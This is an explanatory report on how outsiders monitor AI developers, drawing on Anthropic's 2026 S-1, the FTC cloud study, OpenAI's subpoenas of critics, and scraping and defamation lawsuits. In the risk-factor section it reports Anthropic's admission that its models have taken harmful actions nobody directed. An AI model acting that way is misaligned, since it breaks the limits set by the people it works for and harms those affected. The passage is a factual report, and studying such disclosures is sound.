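SpaceX's S-1 of May 2026 was the most specific filing, showing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity at two data-centre clusters. The investment firm InterCapital valued the deal at up to $45 billion. But either side could end it on 90 days' notice, so at any time SpaceX could count on only about $3.75 billion, or three months' fees.

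Amazon reported gains on its stake in Anthropic, including $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These were paper gains that reflected Anthropic's rising valuation, and they did not show what Amazon could require Anthropic to do. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $10.7 billion in gains for the third quarter of 2025, partly from a private company that it did not name. Unnamed sources identified the company as Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

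Other partners were just as inconsistent about names. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for chips that Anthropic leases. It called the beneficiary "a customer" in its filing but named Anthropic in a press release about the same financing. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 filings. Reading a company's press releases alongside its filings can therefore help, since one may give the name and the other the amount.

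Outsiders saw only a small part of Anthropic's computing commitments. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* could total just over $145 billion, excluding commitments to Google and Broadcom, whose amounts were undisclosed. That is about a sixth of what Anthropic reported in November. Some of the difference came from later deals. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was available, according to the S-1 as quoted by the Hindustan Times. The price in SpaceX's own filing was out of date within five months.

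### What the Federal Trade Commission obtained by order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, can order companies to answer questions and hand over documents for a study without waiting for a share sale or accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A year later its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

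The staff found that the cloud companies had acquired stakes in the developers and various rights, including rights over revenue sharing, consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The cloud companies could also receive sensitive technical and business information that was unavailable to others. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch providers and affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers.

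Readers could not have learned any of this from Amazon's reported gains. But the FTC published only its staff's findings and not the contracts, because the law bars it from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The study was also a one-off, and it predates most of the spending Anthropic has agreed to.

### From confidential draft to public filing

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 registration statement. The SEC reviews such drafts privately if the company publishes the registration statement and earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing on 26 October, filed an amendment with its third-quarter results on 2 November, and set a price range on 10 November, 15 days after announcing the filing. The shares, offered at $83, began trading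 on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

A monitor who cites "the S-1" therefore has to give a date. Several of the most useful facts were missing from the October version.

### Why reports gave four different totals

Between September and November, the press put Anthropic's spending commitments at $518 billion, $807 billion, $895.4 billion and $900.9 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* traces the first two to Reuters and MarketWatch. The last two come from Anthropic's amendments.

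| Total | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Reuters, 29 September, from a confidential draft | The least Anthropic expected to spend on infrastructure over a decade |
| $807 billion | MarketWatch, 26 October, from the first public S-1 | Commitments and potential spending in the deals Anthropic described |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's amendment of 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases signed by then, with payments into 2045 |
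| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's amendment of 10 November | The same categories, eight days later |

The Reuters figure is the lowest partly because it is the oldest and partly because it covers only ten years. Reuters reported that about 80% of the spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

Anthropic left the total blank, so MarketWatch calculated its own. In its article *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, the Kenyan news site Kahawatungu added up the named contracts and got about $637 billion. Anthropic also expected to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD. Adding $150 billion and $20 billion to $637 billion gives $807 billion, which is probably how MarketWatch reached its total.

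If so, the $807 billion includes $170 billion that Anthropic's own total leaves out. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic excluded the Google chips and the AMD deal from the $895.4 billion because neither had a fixed dollar commitment. Leaving the $170 billion out of both totals widens the gap between them from $88 billion to about $258 billion. Smaller agreements, leases and newly signed deals presumably account for the difference. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone grew from $114.5 billion to about $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

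The increase from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion is an ordinary update. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) notes that much of the spending extends to 2045, so comparison with the ten-year Reuters figure is imprecise.

*Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), by the investment site AdValorem, says that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total relates to agreements that a party can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Without those agreements, the total would be about $682 billion. Adding the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals without fixed amounts would bring the $895.4 billion to more than $1 trillion. The amendment's table of contractual obligations adds up to only about $320 billion, probably because it leaves out leases that have not started and deals signed after September.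 Reporters could defend any of these four totals if they described what it included, but none is an amount that Anthropic must pay whatever happens.

### A blank that some readers took for a redaction

Anthropic left the total blank in the October filing and filled it in a week later. IBTimes UK wrote that the total was "redacted", which wrongly suggests that Anthropic was hiding it on some legal ground.

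An analysis in the National Law Review found that the table of contractual obligations was empty in the first confidential version, in five confidential amendments and in the October S-1, although Anthropic kept changing the table's headings and footnotes. The analysis calls this perhaps the most unusual omission in the filing, since companies more often leave out the share price or the number of shares. But it also points out that on 13 November Anthropic's June accounts would have become too old to use, so the company had to add September figures to list after that date.

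A reader can usually tell a redaction from a blank in a preliminary prospectus. A company that redacts part of an exhibit must mark the omission and cite the rule that permits it, while a blank has no such label. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Outsiders can learn from Anthropic's terms of service what customers may not do, but not how many violate the terms or how much those customers pay. In its S-1, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms, according to a Barron's article carried by Mint. On revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

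These customers probably include other AI developers that train their models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic knowingly tolerated these customers, and the company has been trying to limit distillation. The estimate also cannot be very exact, because Anthropic has to guess at violations it has not detected.

Anthropic seems to have added the estimate late. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* found no new detail on distillation revenue in the amendment of 2 November, while the Barron's article uses figures from the version of 10 November. Investors had reason to want the estimate because Anthropic could lose this revenue by enforcing its own rules. That is probably why the estimate appears in a securities filing and not in a safety policy.

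### What Anthropic told investors about safety

In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo describes this as a trigger for extra safety rules. From 2 November onward, monitors can ask whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold and, if so, whether it has done what the policy requires.

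The filing also has 88 risk factors over 93 pages. Their length is weak evidence of candour, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Statements about the past are more informative. In the first risk factor, Anthropic acknowledges that its models "have in the past behaved" in misaligned ways, including taking harmful actions that nobody had directed. Companies have a legal reason to make such admissions. In a 2021 case about Alphabet, the federal appeals court for California held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened.

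Other passages are about the future but bear on safety policy. Anthropic concedes that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

In a review of Anthropic's October S-1 on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded firmer on the day of the listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

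The two positions are compatible, since a company can hold back one unsafe model without slowing its research overall. But Amodei's promise includes no test, and Anthropic alone decides when it is confident enough. If Mowshowitz has read the S-1 correctly, investors should expect Anthropic's pace to depend on its competitors. The promises to delay in its rewritten safety policy already depend on them.

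The financial figures help readers judge how much business pressure Anthropic faces. On 30 September, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and about $70 billion of commitments due within a year. It then received about $79 billion from the share sale. Those bills alone would not force it to release a model early, but a long delay would be expensive because Anthropic has to pay for so much of the computing whether or not anyone uses it.

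### Who controls the company

Anthropic had long described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, as a check on commercial pressure. According to the S-1, the trust elects four of the seven directors through a special class of share. The seven co-founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the trust or the co-founders on these matters.

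The founders' control depends little on how much of the company they own. Each founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing and still have a say in the special share, according to Mint, and four of the seven can decide ordinary questions. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would take charge only after enough founders had left. He considers the trust a good governance body but not a safety body.

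The S-1 shows that the trust shares power with people who also run Anthropic, although the trust's board majority still matters for changes that need the board's approval. A monitor who had read only about the trust might have expected it to make the final decision if Anthropic wanted to abandon a safety promise.

### Why a filing is better evidence than an announcement

A company can owe damages for a mistake or omission in an S-1, even an honest one, while a press release carries little of that legal risk. The company's directors and the banks selling the shares can also owe damages unless they can show that they took reasonable care, as can the auditors for the accounts they certified. They all therefore have their own money at stake when they check the draft, and SEC staff also send questions about it.

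A securities filing can clarify a company's earlier revenue claims. Before filing its S-1, Anthropic announced a "run-rate" above $30 billion, although its actual revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion. Both figures can be true because a run-rate projects recent sales over a year. Anthropic had to define the term in the S-1 as the last 28 days of usage fees multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12.

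The protection has limits. The third-quarter accounts are unaudited, as Rijo points out. The SEC does not check whether a prospectus is accurate. The cover warns that claiming the SEC has approved the document is a "criminal offense", which readers might mistake for a guarantee of the contents. Damages go only to investors who lost money on the shares, so if Anthropic had misdescribed a safety practice and the share price had not fallen when the truth came out, investors would have little to sue over.

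Liability also attaches to the version in force when the sale goes ahead. A company can correct a mistake in an earlier draft without incurring liability, so the final prospectus is the one to quote.

### What the exhibits show and withhold

Companies attach important contracts to an S-1 as exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits in Anthropic's October filing. They include financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, the trust's founding agreement, and two documents that let Amodei vote shares belonging to charities.

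The Broadcom agreement is the largest financing document. Broadcom committed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, from Anthropic in place of rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt each quarter, and Anthropic can never draw the money in cash. The FTC's staff had described investments that flow back to the investor as payment for computing power. The Broadcom agreement discloses the size and interest rate of a similar arrangement with a supplier.

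Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements. Each redaction is marked with three asterisks in square brackets and a reference to Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what filings must contain. This provision lets a company remove information that it treats as private or confidential if the information is also immaterial to investors. Since 2019, companies have not needed advance permission, but SEC staff can ask for the full text and object to the redactions.

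The missing details include the price of each group of chips, several prices for converting debt into shares, and the revenue targets behind Google's funding. Omitting the revenue targets is hard to justify under the rule, because Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on them, and an investor might well want to know how fast Anthropic has to grow to receive it. Anthropic could answer that investors already know the amount and the condition, and that disclosing the exact targets would mostly help competitors. But harm to the company doesn't justify omitting the targets unless they are also immaterial.

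Some contracts are missing from the filings. Rijo's list includes two office leases and a donation-matching plan, but no cloud services agreement with Google, Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX, although these are among Anthropic's largest commitments. This is probably because companies generally do not have to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless the business substantially depends on them, and AI developers routinely buy computing power. In a May letter, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreement with Anthropic. The SEC released the letter in July, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Such letters show which omissions the regulator noticed.

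### What investors do not need to know

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but none provided more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Accounting rules require a company to report any customer above that level, but not to name it. So a monitor who wants to know whether a particular weapons maker or police force is a large customer will usually need other sources.

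The accounts also leave out some information about safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026, and that most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its computing capacity among these uses, so readers cannot tell from the filing how much goes to safety research.

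Developers that stay private disclose even less. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public only because the writer Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified them. They show that close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. Leaked accounts can be accurate, but they come without exhibits, and OpenAI has no duty to update them.

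### The Cerebras request

OpenAI's partners still file with securities regulators, however. In 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of groups critical of the company, used one of those filings in asking California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI's agreement to buy computing hardware and infrastructure from the chipmaker Cerebras Systems. The coalition called OpenAI executives' ties to Cerebras "evidence of self-dealing" in its letter, which Lia Russell describes in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

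The coalition assembled its case from several records:

- Cerebras's website, which listed four people as investors: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman; its president, Greg Brockman; its director Adam D'Angelo; and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever
- Cerebras's filing with the SEC to go public, which disclosed the ties
- OpenAI's own policy requiring people to disclose financial interests
- section 5233 of the California Corporations Code, on transactions in which a nonprofit's directors have a financial interest

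It also cited Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury had rejected the week before because Musk sued too late.

These records are good evidence that the four had invested in a company that OpenAI was paying, but they do not show that anyone broke a rule. OpenAI's policy, as described in the letter, requires disclosure, and the four may have told the board about their stakes and taken no part in the decision. The size of each stake also matters, because the statute applies only to material interests.

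The statute may also apply more narrowly than the letter suggests. It concerns directors, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024. It also governs nonprofits, so OpenAI could argue that it does not cover a contract signed by its for-profit company. Even where it applies, a board can generally approve such a deal if it knows about the director's interest and reasonably concludes that the nonprofit could not have got better terms.

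The answers would be in board minutes and disclosure forms, which OpenAI does not publish. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to compel the company to produce documents about the alleged conflicts, and to find out whether it had withheld details of the contract from his office. The second question particularly concerns Bonta because his office oversees charitable assets in California, and OpenAI had restructured only the previous autumn.

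## Subpoenas, lawsuits and secrecy agreements facing monitors

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised its plan to become a for-profit company. It did so through a US federal lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, had brought to stop the plan. Lawyers for a party to a federal lawsuit can subpoena outsiders without first asking a judge, so OpenAI could demand documents from its critics directly, whereas EyesOnOpenAI had to ask an official to obtain documents from OpenAI.

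### Whom OpenAI subpoenaed

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven groups had said by 20 October 2025 that they had received subpoenas.

| Group | Its work concerning OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Encode | Campaigned for SB 53; filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments |
| The Midas Project | Published the OpenAI Files; organised an open letter about the restructuring |
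| Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology | Joined a campaign against the restructuring |
| Ekō | Ran a petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked for independent oversight of the nonprofit's assets |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns for AI regulation and grades OpenAI in its index |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Opposed the move to a for-profit model |

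A monitor that works mainly from public records can still have sources to protect. The OpenAI Files is a 50-page report on how OpenAI changed from a little-known nonprofit into a large business. The Midas Project, which later accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, released it with another campaign group, the Tech Oversight Project. The report draws on public documents, but Field writes that it also drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project also held private information about the people who signed the open letter, which had more than 10,000 signatures.

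### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, posted the nine requests to Encode himself, and Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces them. Five concerned Encode's dealings with Musk or his associates. Two of those five also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and the Future of Life Institute. Another concerned Musk's offer to buy OpenAI in February 2025, or any other bid. The remaining three had no such limit:

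- the name of every funder, with the amount and date of each contribution
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any possible change to it
- all documents about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI

OpenAI sent the Midas Project similar requests about its funders and governance, but they did not mention SB 53. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that answering would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Field wrote that OpenAI had reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring.

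Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating its critics. He argued that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk. He said the word "all" was standard in a first request, which lawyers then negotiate down. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to align it with other standards.

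Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk had never funded the group or spoken to it. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he had waited to speak out until the governor signed SB 53 so the dispute would not distract from the bill. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics.

Kwon's explanation fits most of the nine requests, but it fits the SB 53 request poorly because OpenAI could have asked only about Musk's involvement in the bill, as it did for the open letter. Lawyers often ask for too much and then negotiate, but Calvin says Encode objected and OpenAI never replied. None of this proves that OpenAI's leaders meant to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that they may have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them poorly, though he wasn't sure that was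 any better.

OpenAI's evidence of links to Musk was thin. Kwon described the Midas Project as having formed suddenly after Musk sued. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never taken Musk's money, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. That dates the group to about March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, so Kwon was roughly right about the timing. But the timing is weak evidence of a link, because many people became interested in OpenAI's structure that spring.

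OpenAI also suspected the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the elderly couple behind the company said they had named it after the street's former name. OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from a real record, and monitors can just as easily make the same mistake.

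### What the courts did

In August 2025 a federal judge let OpenAI pursue counterclaims accusing Musk of harassment and a sham takeover bid, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). The ruling gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to look for people who had helped Musk.

Later that month, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI, at least for the time being, from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any role Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Field quotes a judge as reconsidering an earlier decision to allow such inquiries after "having seen the scope" of what OpenAI wanted. The order concerned the takeover bid and did not decide whether the nonprofits had to answer their subpoenas, though critics have cited it as a rebuke over those subpoenas.

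Under federal rules, someone who is not a party to a lawsuit can object to a subpoena in writing, and the company that sent it must then ask a judge to enforce it. Encode told OpenAI it would not hand over anything. Kwon said that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused other requests, and that the period for gathering evidence had closed.

Encode would have had a good argument in court. In Perry v. Schwarzenegger (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects a campaign's private discussions of strategy unless the other side shows that they are highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere. Encode's internal emails about SB 53 would probably have qualified. Its messages to legislators might not have, because the court limited the protection to a campaign's internal communications.

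The Midas Project might also have claimed a reporter's privilege for its confidential sources. In Shoen v. Shoen (1993), the same court extended that privilege to the author of an investigative book because he was gathering news for the public, even though he did not work for a newspaper. But a judge can override the privilege when a party badly needs the information.

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, called it highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit over a friend-of-the-court brief. He added that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology had not filed briefs in the case. Page disclosed that he had worked with several of the groups. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, told Field that he found it "really hard" to see the relevance of whether Musk had funded the groups. Grimmelmann's objection may go too far, given OpenAI's harassment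 claim, but it is a fair criticism of the requests about legislation.

The jury's rejection of Musk's case in 2026, for suing too late, says nothing about whether OpenAI's subpoenas were reasonable.

### What the subpoenas cost

There seems to be no published total for the groups' legal costs. Calvin told Field free legal help had saved Encode, which had three full-time employees, thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee, said it had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. A bill at the upper end of Calvin's estimate could have used up much of that.

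Johnston then tried to buy insurance against legal claims, but every insurer he approached refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. This may be the most lasting harm, because although The Midas Project could refuse to hand over documents, it had no way to make an insurer cover its next report.

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that people were discussing the subpoenas instead of OpenAI's restructuring, which the company completed that October. Months before it was subpoenaed, her foundation had told OpenAI that it had no relationship with Musk.

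### Copying pages against a website's terms

The social media company X, which Musk owns, sued a monitor over how it had gathered its evidence, which OpenAI did not do to any of these groups. The monitor, a nonprofit called the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), had scraped posts from X (copied them with software) and used them in reports criticising X for leaving up hateful posts and disinformation. X's terms of service prohibited scraping, so X sued in July 2023 for breach of contract, among other claims. It sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

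Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", according to Kolodny, in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. Advertisers had left because of what the reports said, not because of the scraping. A company seeking compensation for damage to its reputation normally has to sue for defamation and prove that the statements were false, which X had not tried to do. The Knight Institute and three other civil-liberties organisations had urged the court not to let companies use contract claims to avoid that burden.

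Breyer did not rule that researchers may ignore a website's terms, and a company that could show the scraping itself had harmed it would have a stronger claim. X appealed. Other federal cases in California also leave monitors with only partial protection:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022) | The Ninth Circuit held that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the federal anti-hacking law. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. |
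| Meta v. Bright Data (2024) | A judge found that Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. Meta dropped the case. |
| X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024) | A judge held that federal copyright law overrode X's attempt to use its terms to control the copying of users' public posts. |

Monitors are therefore safest when they copy public pages without logging in, and slowly enough not to burden the site. The reasoning in X's case against Bright Data may help them less with safety policies, because X did not own its users' posts, whereas a developer normally owns the copyright in its own policy. Saving a policy to compare versions and criticise the changes is probably fair use, but republishing whole documents is somewhat riskier.

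Researchers who test a model usually need an account and have to accept the developer's terms to get one. If the developer dislikes the research, it can close the account without going to court. That would end a long-running project such as AI Watchman's checks on refusals.

### Lawsuits over published findings

X did better in Texas against Media Matters, an American watchdog. In November 2023 Media Matters published screenshots of major companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts on X, and several advertisers suspended their spending. X sued for business disparagement and interference with its contracts. It mainly alleged that Media Matters had set up an account and repeatedly refreshed the page to produce pairings of advertisements and posts that ordinary users almost never saw. In August 2024 a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, refused to dismiss the case.

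The two cases went differently partly because of anti-SLAPP laws. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit meant to punish someone for speaking on a public issue. Most US states let a defendant ask a court to throw out such a claim before legal costs mount. Under California's law, the plaintiff must show a real chance of winning, and usually pays the defendant's legal fees if it fails. Breyer used that law to strike out several of X's claims against CCDH.

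Texas has an anti-SLAPP law too, but the federal appeals court covering Texas held in 2019 that the law does not apply in federal court. A company can therefore improve its chances by choosing where to sue. Anti-SLAPP laws apply to legal claims and generally not to subpoenas, so they would have been little help to the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed.

X also sued Media Matters in Ireland. A California judge ordered X to stop, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long before trying to move the dispute to California (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). In a US defamation case, a well-known company has to prove that a statement was false and that the publisher knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. Irish law presumes that a defamatory statement is false and requires the publisher to prove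 it true. A federal law protects money a group holds in the United States by stopping American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. The group still has to pay to defend itself abroad.

Defending a case can be ruinous even for a group that might win. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees in 20 months, fighting X and related government investigations. X also demanded information about Media Matters' donors. In October 2024 the appeals court covering Texas temporarily blocked an order to hand over that information, finding that the demand was probably disproportionate to the needs of the case. OpenAI's request that Encode identify all its funders might have met the same objection.

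### Agreements that keep staff from talking

Former employees can often confirm what documents only suggest, such as whether a company finished a safety test before a release. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been telling departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed, so a reporter could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or was not free to make them. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and made the terms public.

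Within days OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former staff from the promise, keeping it only where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. During the argument over the subpoenas, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, recalled the episode as the company's most significant crisis and said it had understood and corrected its mistake. Mowshowitz, usually a harsh critic of OpenAI's legal tactics, agrees on thezvi that the company acted quickly once Kokotajlo spoke out.

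Former OpenAI staff still owe the company confidentiality. They can now say they consider it careless, but they may not be free to confirm the date of an internal test, a detail monitors often need. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or managers, but not those who tell a journalist or a watchdog.

Courts are also a difficult alternative. When a group of former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's case, the judge refused because the brief made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her. She did accept a brief from Encode.

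Other companies still enforce such agreements. In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive, to stop promoting her memoir about the company. Her publisher had not signed an agreement and kept selling the book. Monitors usually haven't signed one either, though a company could accuse them of persuading someone to break a contract. X made such a claim against CCDH over a login that another organisation had shared.

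### Why monitors deserve scrutiny too

Monitors can damage a company's reputation, and some ask officials to investigate or legislators to act, so a company can reasonably want to know whether a competitor is paying for that work. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary told the San Francisco Standard that the groups kept avoiding the question of who funded them, and that some backers might hold stakes worth billions of dollars in OpenAI's competitors.

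Some connections of this kind are real. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and the institute's index now ranks Anthropic first. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, was one of the index's seven reviewers in 2026, the year after OpenAI subpoenaed both organisations. These connections don't show that the grades are wrong, and Anthropic also does well in the Transparency Index. But readers should know about the connections before relying on the grades.

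This is a good argument for publishing a list of large donors, but a much weaker one for giving a company the names of small donors or a group's correspondence with legislators and former employees. Disclosure also may not prevent a subpoena. Page says Encode's brief already contained funding information, while Kwon says Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Both could be right, because a group can reveal who paid for a brief without listing everyone who funds its other work.

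### How monitors can lower the risk

A monitor is best protected when readers can check its findings against the primary document. Truth is a defence to defamation, and a dated copy of a page is easier to defend in court than someone's memory of it. The monitor should also describe how it produced any test result. Media Matters would have been less exposed if it had explained how it set up its account and how often the advertisements appeared beside the posts.

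Findings and inferences belong in separate sentences. "OpenAI published no risk tier for this model" is a finding, while "OpenAI therefore violated SB 53" is an inference that a court might reject. American courts generally protect opinions when the writer discloses accurate facts behind them, so a monitor that shows its reasoning is safer than one that states only the inference.

Inviting the company to reply before publication also helps to show, if the company later sues, that the monitor did not recklessly ignore the truth, especially if the report includes the reply. Mistakes found after publication need a prompt, dated correction, which in some states can also reduce damages.

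Groups should publish their large funders, along with any stake those funders hold in an AI developer, before a company asks. They should also buy insurance before releasing a critical report, since Johnston found it was too late afterwards. Once a group expects a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve relevant records, so it should decide before then which names it needs to include in notes from confidential sources.

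## How drug trials, mining contracts and banks are monitored

Monitors of AI companies usually have to work out what a company is obliged to publish, look for the document, and accept the legal risk of reporting that it is missing. In three older fields, governments have taken over part of that work. Sponsors of US drug trials must enter them in a public register with dates, so anyone can list the overdue trials. More than 50 countries have joined a scheme that requires them to publish their oil, gas and mining contracts. Bank examiners can read almost any record in a bank but must keep what they find secret.

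### Registering a trial before anyone knows the result

In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing trials that cast doubt on its antidepressant Paxil as a treatment for children and teenagers. The company settled and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. A company that publishes only its successful trials can mislead doctors without printing anything false, and outsiders cannot ask for the results of trials they don't know about.

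The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires sponsors of most drug and device trials to register them on a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Sponsors must then report results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The law exempts phase 1 trials, which are small early studies, and lets sponsors delay reporting while they seek approval for a product. Leading medical journals also refuse to publish trials that sponsors did not register in advance.

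### How the TrialsTracker finds overdue results

Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford launched the FDAAA TrialsTracker in 2018. They designed it to run automatically:

1. The software downloads the whole register every working day.
2. It picks out the trials that the law covers, using registered details such as the phase, the location and whether the FDA regulates the product.
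3. It adds a year to the primary completion date, or longer if the sponsor has certified a delay.
4. It allows 30 more days for officials to check submitted results, then marks any trial without results as overdue.
5. It ranks sponsors by how many of their trials have reported.

The team used this method in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), a cohort study in The Lancet. By September 2019, 4,209 trials were due to report results. Sponsors had submitted results for 2,686 of them (63.8%), but on time for only 1,722 (40.9%). The odds of complying were about three times as high for drug and device companies as for universities, hospitals and other sponsors outside industry and the US government. Sponsors with many trials were also much more likely to comply than those with few, probably because they employ people to handle the paperwork.

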